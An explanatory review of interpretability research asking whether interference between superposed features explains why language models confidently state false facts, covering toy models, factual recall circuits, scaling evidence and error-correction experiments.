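# Does interference between superposed features cause language models to confabulate?

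## The interference hypothesis and its rivals

A language model can answer many questions from memory, without a document or search engine. Researchers call these closed-book questions. Some of the answers are false, and the model often gives them in the same assured tone as the true ones. Clinicians call something similar in people confabulation. Some patients with brain damage fill gaps in their memory with false stories, without meaning to deceive. A language model confabulates when it makes a false factual statement from memory without signalling doubt.

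Language models appear to represent many more properties of text than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap and can interfere with one another. According to the interference hypothesis, this interference causes all or much of the models' confabulation.

Much of the literature uses the looser word "hallucination". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with that word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They reserve "confabulation" for a narrower class of confident errors that persist however the question is reworded.

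In a typical case, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper, but one written by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper. Declining in this way, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention.

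The model gave the false answer in two steps. It produced a wrong candidate, a title that suits a deep-learning researcher, and then failed to withhold it, although it did withhold an answer about Batson. Explaining one step does not explain the other. If overlapping representations made the wrong title the top candidate, the model could still have said that it was unsure. If it had no title stored under Karpathy's name, that would explain why it had no correct title to give, but not why it answered anyway. It apparently had no title to give for Batson either, and in that case it said so. Withholding answers well depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right.

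### Features, overlap and interference

A model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input, or of the output the model is about to produce, that the model represents in this space, such as that the text is French or that the next word should be a city. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions. Each feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ and a strength *f*ᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. The familiar evidence for treating features as directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

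A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, which forces some directions to overlap. The cost appears when a later layer reads a feature back. If every direction has length one and the layer simply measures how far the vector extends along *w*ⱼ, it gets

reading of feature *j* = *f*ⱼ + Σ *f*ᵢ cos θᵢⱼ,

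where the sum runs over all the other features and θᵢⱼ is the angle between two directions. The sum is the interference. A feature active at strength 5 whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with that of an absent feature makes the absent one read as 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues argued that a network can still benefit from overlapping features. Most features are rare, so they are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step that sets small or negative values to zero can remove much of the interference. Overlap therefore doesn't always cause errors. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Concept Search* that if only a few features are active and there is no noise, an ideal decoder can recover every feature's strength exactly, even when some directions lie close together. With noise, similar directions make recovery fragile. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes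 how interference can even help when features tend to occur together, because their overlap reinforces the correct reading.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers found millions of features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. One of them responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, as Beckmann and Queloz recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding or removing the feature's direction in the activations and observing what changes. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden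 Gate Bridge. However, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) points out that changing one feature also changes the influence of others aligned with it, so a steering experiment can create some of the interference it is meant to study.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write the stream's state after any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. Much factual lookup seems to happen in the MLPs. In the idealised picture of *Deep Learning Models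 Also Recall Features* (2026), the weights from a "Michael Jordan" feature to output features are the stored facts about Jordan, and the layer adds those facts to the stream whenever the feature activates.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the route for sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should end in "Apple". They worked with GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and only with sentences that the models completed correctly. They found three steps:

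1. Early layers, mostly through their MLPs, enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of the subject's attributes.
2. The relation ("is owned by") passes to the last position in the sentence.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

To locate these steps, they blocked attention between chosen positions. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. They also listed the 50 words closest to the subject's vector, and in the later layers nearly half of those words were attributes of the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the list included "football", "NFL" and "retired". Just before the model produces its answer, then, one vector carries many related attributes, and the model has to select one.

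Newer models follow the same outline less closely. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the right attribute. The set usually contained several layers, often not adjacent, and for most facts at least one other set also worked. This redundancy may give a fact some protection, because a disturbance on one route need not affect another. The location of recall also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places it in the early MLPs of most GPT-type models and in the early attention of most Qwen models.

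### Three versions of the hypothesis

Read-out interference happens while the model is answering, when several active features have overlapping directions and a later layer misreads one of them. Lu and colleagues propose that it causes mistakes when models have to combine concepts. The Spanish prompt "la capital de España es" requires both the fact about Spain's capital and the features of the Spanish language, and if the two lie at a small angle, the model may fail to distinguish them. The same interference could occur in the crowded subject vector that Geva and colleagues found.

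Storage interference happens during training. The same weights hold many facts, so an update that stores one fact changes the recall of others with similar representations. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) describe an example from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning. This can happen even if Bergadena and Milan never appear in the same question, which distinguishes storage interference from misreading at the moment of the answer. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard superposition in the weights as a central obstacle to describing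 a model's circuits in general, not just on one example.

In the remaining version, interference stops the model from withholding an answer. A recognition error occurs when a model internally treats a name or question as known although it lacks the answer. Interference could cause this error if an unfamiliar name overlapped with familiar names, or with whatever features mark a name as familiar, strongly enough to switch off abstention. But the error can also occur without interference. For example, a model could correctly recognise Karpathy's name as familiar without knowing the title of any of his papers. This version therefore requires evidence both that a recognition error occurred and that overlap caused it.

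### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative is that the model never learned the fact. Kim and colleagues distinguish facts that are absent from the training data, such as events after the training cutoff, from facts that are present but underlearned. In both cases, the model has no usable memory for interference to corrupt.

A learned association can also override a known fact. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues see a counterpart in language models, where associations in the immediate context can dominate next-word prediction. The model has learned those associations accurately, but they lead to the wrong answer in this case.

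A model may also confabulate because it fails to retrieve a fact it has stored. It may retrieve the fact when the question is worded one way but not another. Errors can also arise in decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into words. If decoding picks words at random according to those probabilities, it will sometimes pick a wrong word even when the right one was the most probable.

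Training may also reward guessing. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible guess scores better than no guess. Fine-tuning can make this worse. Kaplan and colleagues describe an account in which a model rewarded for answering every training example learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. They also test whether models simply run short of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones near the limit of what the weights can hold. A capacity shortage resembles storage interference, but it should cause broad losses that grow with the number of facts, whereas interference should cause losses concentrated among similar facts.

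### What each account predicts

The accounts imply different results when an experimenter changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. In the table, "overlap" means overlap between the representations of different entities (people, places and other named things), and "scoring" means a change in training that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

| Account | Greater width | More overlap between entities | More exposure to the fact | New phrasing | Repeated sampling | Scoring that penalises errors |
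|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out interference | Fewer errors | More errors when overlapping features are active together | Little change unless training moves the directions apart | Answer can change, because other features are active | Same error tends to recur | Same wrong candidate, more often withheld |
| Storage interference | Fewer errors | More errors, mainly on similar facts | Fewer errors on that fact, perhaps more on its neighbours | Error mostly persists | Error mostly persists | Same wrong candidate, more often withheld |
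| Interference causing a recognition error | Fewer false recognitions | More answers about unknown names that resemble known ones | Error disappears once the model has the answer | Model can switch between answering and abstaining | Guesses vary, readiness to answer persists | Fewer errors, but false recognitions remain where overlap does |
| Fact never learned | No help if the fact is absent | No effect on whether the model is wrong | Large fall in errors | Wrong in every wording | Guesses scatter | Abstentions replace many errors |
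| Learned association wins | Little direct effect | No effect beyond shared contexts | Fewer errors as the fact gains on its rival | Error follows the cue words | Same error tends to recur | Smaller effect if the association brings high confidence |
| Fact held but not recalled, or lost in decoding | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fewer errors | Some wordings recover the fact | Right answer appears in some samples | More abstention, even on facts the model holds |
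| Training rewards guessing | No direct effect | No effect | Fewer occasions to guess | Permission to say "I don't know" helps most | Guesses vary | Largest shift from errors to abstention |

Overlap is the most informative of these changes, because only the interference accounts predict that errors rise with overlap itself, but it is also the hardest to isolate. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) draws on a long literature in which features overlap because their meanings are related, and not merely because space is limited. Two cities with similar vectors probably also appear in similar sentences. If a model gives one city's country for the other, the small angle between their vectors is equally consistent with read-out interference and a learned association. Kaplan and colleagues came closer to a clean test by attaching synthetic facts either to name-like strings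 or to random identifiers, and varying the number of facts separately.

Finding that wider models make fewer errors does little to distinguish interference from its rivals. A wider model has more weights as well as more dimensions, and developers usually train it on more text, so fewer errors would be consistent with nearly every account. Rephrasing a question works well for telling whether the model lacks a fact or holds it. But if another wording recovers the answer, interference is only one possible reason the first wording failed.

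Read-out interference, storage interference, missing facts, learned associations and failures of recall could each explain how a wrong candidate answer arises. Recognition errors and rewards for guessing could explain why the model does not withhold it. Several of these explanations can apply to a single answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku may never have learned the title of a Karpathy paper well enough to recall it. It may have produced a famous title instead because it associates him with deep learning. His familiar name may also have suppressed the caution that the model showed about Batson, and training may have left the model too ready to answer in general. None of this requires interference, but overlap between features could still have helped cause the model to lose the right title, choose the wrong one or answer without enough caution. Only an intervention on the overlap itself could show whether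 it did.

### How secure is superposition itself?

Superposition is easy to demonstrate in small networks whose features the experimenter has chosen. Elhage and colleagues did this, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things and that sparse autoencoders find more interpretable directions than a model has dimensions. Both observations have other possible explanations. Neurons can respond to several things even when a network has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately, and methods like sparse autoencoders can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

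*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two reasons for caution. First, if perpendicular feature directions are tilted relative to the neurons, each neuron will respond to several features even though the features don't overlap. Second, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that the directions belong to the model. A separate quantitative argument draws on how a model's prediction error falls as its width grows. But the fit treats individual tokens as the features and covers only the output head, the final step that converts the residual stream into word probabilities, and not the intermediate layers, where much of factual recall takes place.

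The three versions of the interference hypothesis do not depend equally on the model having more features than dimensions. Facts about Milan and Bergadena could interfere with each other because city-like names have similar representations, even in a model with enough dimensions for every feature. Evidence that similar facts overwrite one another would therefore support storage interference, but it would not show whether the model has more features than dimensions.

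## How interference arises in toy models

Most research on interference goes back to a toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022, a network so small and artificial that the experimenter knows every feature in it. In the field of compressed sensing, mathematicians had long studied the underlying problem of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. The toy model showed that a simple neural network will start compressing its features like this during ordinary training, without being told to. It also makes the resulting errors easy to calculate.

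### The 2022 model

The network squeezes a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and then tries to restore the list. The input *x* holds one number per feature. Multiplying it by a matrix *W*, whose columns are the feature directions, gives the shorter vector:

*h* = *Wx*

The network then computes its output from *h* alone:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Multiplying by *W*ᵀ gives a reading of each feature that includes interference. The bias *b* adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU, a nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on features the experimenter has marked as important.

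In the sparse training data, each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and 5 dimensions, then varied that probability. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the five most important ones, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it kept more of them and let their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, this overlap never reduces the network's error, however rare the features are.

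Shi and colleagues explain the switch with a smaller case. Take two features that are either on or off, each on with probability *p*, and a single dimension to hold them. The network could store one feature perfectly and ignore the other, which gives an expected squared error of *p*. Or it could store them in opposite directions, one as +1 and the other as −1. When only one is on, the ReLU removes the negative reading of the other, and the output is exactly right. When both are on, they cancel, and the output contains neither. Both features are then wrong, but this happens with probability *p*², so the expected error is 2*p*². If each feature is on 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.05 for ignoring one feature and 0.005 for sharing the dimension.

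The same reasoning applies to larger networks, where a slightly negative bias helps because it lets the ReLU remove small positive interference as well as negative interference. The remaining errors occur on inputs with several active features, which are rare in training and so contribute little to the training loss.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained the network on five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The five feature directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length one, the cosine between neighbours is 0.309 and the cosine between all other pairs is −0.809. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to cancel a neighbour's overlap.

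The table gives each feature's reading before the bias, and its output after the bias and the ReLU, for two inputs. Active features have strength 1.

| Feature | Reading, only 1 active | Output | Reading, 1 and 3 active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

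When the input contains only feature 1, the network correctly outputs feature 1, though the bias shrinks its value from 1 to 0.691. When the input contains both features 1 and 3, the network outputs only feature 2, which was absent from the input.

This happens because features 1 and 3 point 144 degrees apart, so most of their length cancels and the remainder points exactly along feature 2, which lies halfway between them. The resulting vector *h* is identical to the one feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.618. A better decoder would therefore need extra information to avoid the error, such as a guarantee that features are always fully on or fully off. Without it, a decoder that chooses the explanation with the fewest active features would also pick feature 2. Nothing in the vector indicates that this reading is doubtful, so the example is a reasonable small-scale model of confabulation.

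Trained networks offset the shrinkage by making the directions slightly longer than one, but this doesn't remove the false reading. If the directions are long enough for a feature active on its own to come out at full strength, and the bias is adjusted to match, the false reading for feature 2 grows from 0.309 to 0.447, while features 1 and 3 still come out as zero.

This would rarely happen in training. With five features each active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain exactly one and only about 2% contain two or more. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which produce no phantom. If features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, each one's overlap with the other exactly offsets the bias, so both come out at 1 and no other feature appears. Even for a pair like 1 and 3, the phantom appears only if their strengths add up to more than 1. The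 pentagon therefore fails on well under 2% of its training inputs, and it keeps five features where two would otherwise fit.

Shi and colleagues describe a different arrangement, also in two dimensions, with three features at 120 degrees to one another. The model recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone, but when all three are equally active they cancel completely, and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input. Interference can therefore erase active features as well as make absent ones appear active, and only the second error resembles a confident false statement.

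### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Two dimensions leave very little room for features. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025), and two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√*d* in size, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

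Suppose *k* features are active at strength 1. The reading of an absent feature is the sum of *k* small numbers that partly cancel because their signs are random. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is about √(*k*/*d*). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for random directions these readings follow a bell curve of almost exactly that width. We can therefore count errors if we assume that the model stores a million features and that a later layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds some threshold.

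| Active features | Dimensions | Threshold | Standard deviation | Absent features read as present | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4,096 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.00008 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.5 | 0.156 | about 690 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.156 | 0.8 | about 5.5 |
| 100 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 3 | practically 0 |

With 100 active features, the threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. Only about one in 1,500 absent features crosses it, but with a million absent features, false readings outnumber the real features almost seven to one. With 25 active features, the threshold is 6.4 standard deviations from the mean, and a false reading occurs about once in 13,000 inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives a more cautious bound that doesn't assume a bell curve. Under that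 bound, the chance of any error larger than 0.5 with 25 active features is below 0.3%.

This kind of interference therefore increases sharply with the number of active features. It does essentially no harm up to a certain number, but overwhelms the signal at four times that number.

At a threshold of 0.5, the layer reports roughly 10,000 absent features as present for every present feature it misses, because far more features are absent than present. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes nearly all of these false positives but loses five or six of every 100 present features. Li and colleagues show that, because absent features outnumber present ones, the best threshold for recovering every feature lies above the midpoint. A network trained to avoid both kinds of error would presumably also learn a higher threshold, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 probably overstates how often a trained network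 would produce false positives.

However, assuming random directions may be too optimistic. The square root in √(*k*/*d*) arises because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. If 100 active features all overlap an absent one by 1/64 with the same sign, nothing cancels and the absent feature reads 1.56, higher than a feature that is present. Li and colleagues prove that an adversary who knows the directions and chooses the active features to exploit them can make interference grow in proportion to *k*. Protecting a network against every such choice requires a width that grows roughly with the square of *k*, whereas a width proportional to *k* is enough for a typical input, up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of features.

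According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, and attackers get around this by activating combinations of features that never occur in natural text or images. Factual questions probably fall between these two cases. Nobody chooses them to cause interference, but the attributes in a quarterback's subject vector are related and plausibly interfere in the same direction.

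### Interference weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features. In the toy model, each input feature should connect to its own output with a weight of one and to every other output with a weight of zero. The effective weights are the entries of *W*ᵀ*W*, and when feature directions overlap, many entries that should be zero are not. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted connections interference weights. They consider defining them either by how far a weight departs from the one an uncompressed network would have or by whether deleting the weight makes the network's predictions worse.

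The main example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. That makes 10,000 effective connections, of which 100 are wanted and 9,900 are by-products of compressing the features through *W*, which has only 2,000 entries. In a language model, a fact might consist of a strong connection from a "Michael Jordan" feature to "basketball". An interference weight would be a weak connection from the Jordan feature to something that no training text linked with him.

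To tell the two kinds of weight apart, Olah and colleagues trained a second copy of the network from a different random starting point, with different random data from the same source. They plotted each weight in the first copy against the same weight in the second. The real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other, as expected if they depend on how the features happened to be arranged. After longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still did not match between the copies.

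The plots resemble some that Anthropic researchers had made earlier from small one-layer language models. Josh Batson first suggested that those earlier plots might show interference. The resemblance is the main evidence that interference weights exist outside toy networks, and it is fairly weak. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting.

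Size alone doesn't distinguish real weights from interference weights. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of wanted connections, the two kinds overlapped in size. One of the language-model features showed the same overlap. Discarding all the small weights would therefore remove real ones and leave some interference behind.

Comparing training runs could in principle help identify the cause of a confabulation too. Two language models trained on the same text from different starting points should tend to give different false answers if the cause is accidental overlap between features, whereas they should give the same false answer if the cause is an association in the text. The comparison can separate these causes only if the overlap is accidental.

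### When overlap helps

In most toy models the features are independent, so overlap between them is just noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained the 2022 toy model on about 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia text, in which words are not independent, instead of artificial data. It used a bag-of-words representation, which records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage and ignores their order.

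The network placed related words close together, which is the opposite of what it should do to minimise interference. "Christmas" overlapped with "December", so when both words occurred, "December" helped the network restore "Christmas". The researchers call this constructive interference.

The clearest example is "Beatles". When the input contained only that word, the network could hardly restore it. In real passages it did much better, because the band members' surnames and other associated words added to the reading. Context improved the result for 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words occurred without the band's name, the negative bias and the ReLU kept the name out of the output.

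These results complicate the interference hypothesis in two ways. First, reducing overlap would not always reduce errors. Removing the overlap between "Beatles" and the words it occurs with, without giving "Beatles" its own dimension, would leave the network almost unable to represent it. Second, read-out interference is no longer distinct from a learned association. The words overlap because they occur together in the training text, so the network stores the association as overlap. Two training runs would probably produce the same overlap, so comparing them would no longer identify the error as interference.

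Constructive interference should fail when the input breaks the usual pattern. According to the study, overlap learned from training data will fit imperfectly if a new passage has different correlations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network has to read without help from the words that usually appear together. A question about an obscure musician who worked with famous ones has a similar structure. The famous context would raise the reading of the famous answer, and only the threshold would keep that answer out. The bag-of-words network usually handled unusual combinations correctly in the examples shown, but it only had to judge which words were present, not supply a missing fact.

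### How loss falls with width

If overlap between features makes a model less accurate, wider models should do better by a predictable amount. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives that amount from the same toy model. When there are far more features than dimensions and the features spread out as evenly as possible, the average squared overlap between two of them is about one divided by the width. Squared overlaps determine the toy network's loss (its average error), so the loss should also fall as one over the width, halving when the width doubles. In the paper's simulations, this held for many different distributions of feature frequency, provided that the network represented all its features.

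They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the models' prediction loss to a constant plus a term that falls as a power of width. The theory predicts an exponent of 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The squared overlaps between token vectors in the output head also fell roughly as one over the width.

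This is good evidence that overlap at the output head shrinks with width as the geometry predicts. It is much weaker evidence about factual recall, because the overlaps were measured only at the output head and the loss is averaged over every token in ordinary text, most of which don't involve recalling a fact. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth could account for part of the trend.

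In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted separate terms for width, depth and training. For a model that balances the three most efficiently, they attribute a third of the avoidable loss to limited width, a sixth to limited depth and half to limited training. They describe the width result for Pythia alone as less conclusive, because those models cover a narrow range of sizes, and rely more on the Chinchilla data. Even if their interpretation is right, interference would explain a minority of the avoidable loss.

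The number of false readings also doesn't fall in proportion to the loss. In the many-dimensional example, going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions halves the average squared overlap but cuts the number of phantom features from about 690 to 3. If read-out interference from random overlap caused most confabulation, one might expect confabulation to drop sharply at some width instead of declining gradually. However, a wider model may also keep more features active at once, and if that number doubled along with the width, the noise would stay the same.

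Besides interference, the toy model can fail by leaving some features out altogether. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained it at many widths on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature, and the loss fell as one over the width. Below it, the network left some features out, even though all were equally common and equally important. When frequencies differed, the network was more likely to give the common features a direction. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

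A network that is too narrow therefore fits a version of the rival explanation, in which the model lacks the rare fact. The network lacks room for more feature directions, which is separate from any limit on how many bits of factual knowledge its weights can hold.

### From phantom features to false answers

Toy networks allow the kind of experiment that would settle the question for language models. Because the true features are known, a researcher can measure the overlap exactly and change it by making the data more or less sparse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) did this with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that the amount of superposition controlled how easily an attacker could fool the network. This result and the pentagon example establish that overlap can cause errors, including the appearance of a feature that the input didn't contain.

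A phantom feature does not necessarily lead to a false sentence. The toy network computes its output in a single step, and its training penalizes an error in any feature. A language model has dozens of further layers after most points where a feature is read, and an error matters only if it changes the next word. To produce a confabulation, a phantom would have to outscore the correct answer, if the model has one, without triggering whatever makes the model decline to answer. The toy calculations don't show how often that happens. Training also pushes a language model to prevent these errors where they would make its predictions sufficiently worse, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) suggests that real models do correct some of them.

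## How far language models correct interference

Unlike the toy network, a language model computes new features from old ones across many layers. If every layer passed its interference on to the next, the errors could compound. For a feature with a value of 1, an initial error of 0.02 that grew by 50% at each layer would exceed the feature itself after ten layers. Working models evidently avoid this, so either they have little interference to begin with or they remove it between layers.

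*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents one way to reduce interference. It studies networks that compute with overlapping features, for example by detecting every pair of features that are present together. Using one neuron per pair would require a very large number of neurons, so each neuron can instead take input from a random subset of the features and activate when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair then gives a reading for that pair, plus some noise from other active features. A chain of such layers can amplify the noise exponentially, so each computing layer is followed by a correction layer that returns the same set of features with much less interference. With these extra layers, a network of width *d* can compute with roughly *d*^1.5 features at every step, even when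 there are many steps.

A correction layer has to keep large readings and shrink small ones. The toy network did this with a separate threshold for each feature, but a layer with fewer neurons than features must do it with shared neurons. The function tanh³, for example, turns a reading of 1 into 0.44 and a reading of 0.1 into 0.001, so a signal that was 10 times the noise becomes about 450 times the noise. A layer that does this responds strongly to a disturbance along one feature direction and weakly to a mixture of small amounts of many features, which is called feature-specific error correction.

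The proof assumes that features are either on or off, that few are on at once, and that the incoming interference is already small. It shows that correction is possible, not that trained language models do it.

### Activation plateaus

Researchers look for correction by disturbing a model's activations and observing whether the disturbance persists. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, ran pairs of texts that differed only in the last token through GPT-2 Large. They blended the early activations of one text into those of the other in small steps. For some pairs, the output hardly changed over most of the steps and then switched abruptly. The stretches with little change are called activation plateaus. For other pairs, the output changed steadily, without a plateau.

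The plateaus became flatter with each additional layer between the disturbance and the measurement. They vanished when the researchers held the MLP outputs constant, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. So the MLPs, which seem to do much of the factual lookup, also do most of the flattening. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that such regions emerge during training and become more distinct in larger models.

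Error correction would produce plateaus, but Hänni and colleagues call them only "weak evidence" for it. Any model that gives the right output for many slightly different inputs must be insensitive to small changes, with or without superposition. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) also found that artificial activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features lacked the plateaus of real ones, which complicates the error-correction explanation. Either those features were poor estimates of the model's own features, or a plateau depends on more than which features are present.

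### Do models favour feature directions?

If correction is specific to features, a model should resist a mixture of two features better than it resists either one alone. Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, using six open models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5. They rotated the layer 2 activation vector of a short text's last token towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction could produce.

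Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions. The gender direction, for example, is the average difference between the activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 contrastive directions, covering 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and tested the 318 pairs with little overlap.

Take a mixture that only just breaks the plateau. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of the two directions in it, each as a fraction of the amount that breaks the plateau alone. The researchers fitted the curve

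*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1

to the measurements and estimated *p*. When *p* is 2, the curve is a circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, only the total length of the disturbance matters, so a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction and neither direction is privileged. When *p* is above 2, the curve bulges outwards towards a square. A mixture then has to be larger than a pure disturbance to have the same effect, which means that the model is especially sensitive to the pure directions.

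A model with *p* = 2 could still be more sensitive to some directions than to others. But it could have at most as many independent sensitivities as dimensions, and superposition requires the model to treat more directions than that as special.

The last column of the table, which follows from the curve, gives the extra length that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs.

| Directions | Mean *p* (95% interval) | Median *p* | Extra length for an even mixture |
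|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Main axes of variation in the activations (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Average differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

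The differences between unrelated texts are the strictest control. Like the contrastive directions, they come from real activations, but the paired texts have no concept in common. The researchers also turned contrastive directions gradually towards random ones, and *p* fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The mean *p* for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in all six models, and with other layers and other measures of the response.

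An extra 5% is a small advantage, but it would matter more for interference, which spreads over many features. If the same rule held for 100 perpendicular feature directions, an even mixture of them would have to be 35% longer than a pure disturbance at *p* = 2.3, and more than twice as long at *p* = 3. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only pairs.

The true exponent may well be higher than 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on toy networks that remove noise from their input and have 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as neurons. *p* was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, which is close to the language models' values. Contrastive directions are imperfect estimates of features, so they probably understate *p* in the same way. However, the toy networks use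 the tanh³ function, which favours large readings by design, so the test supports the method more than any particular value of *p*.

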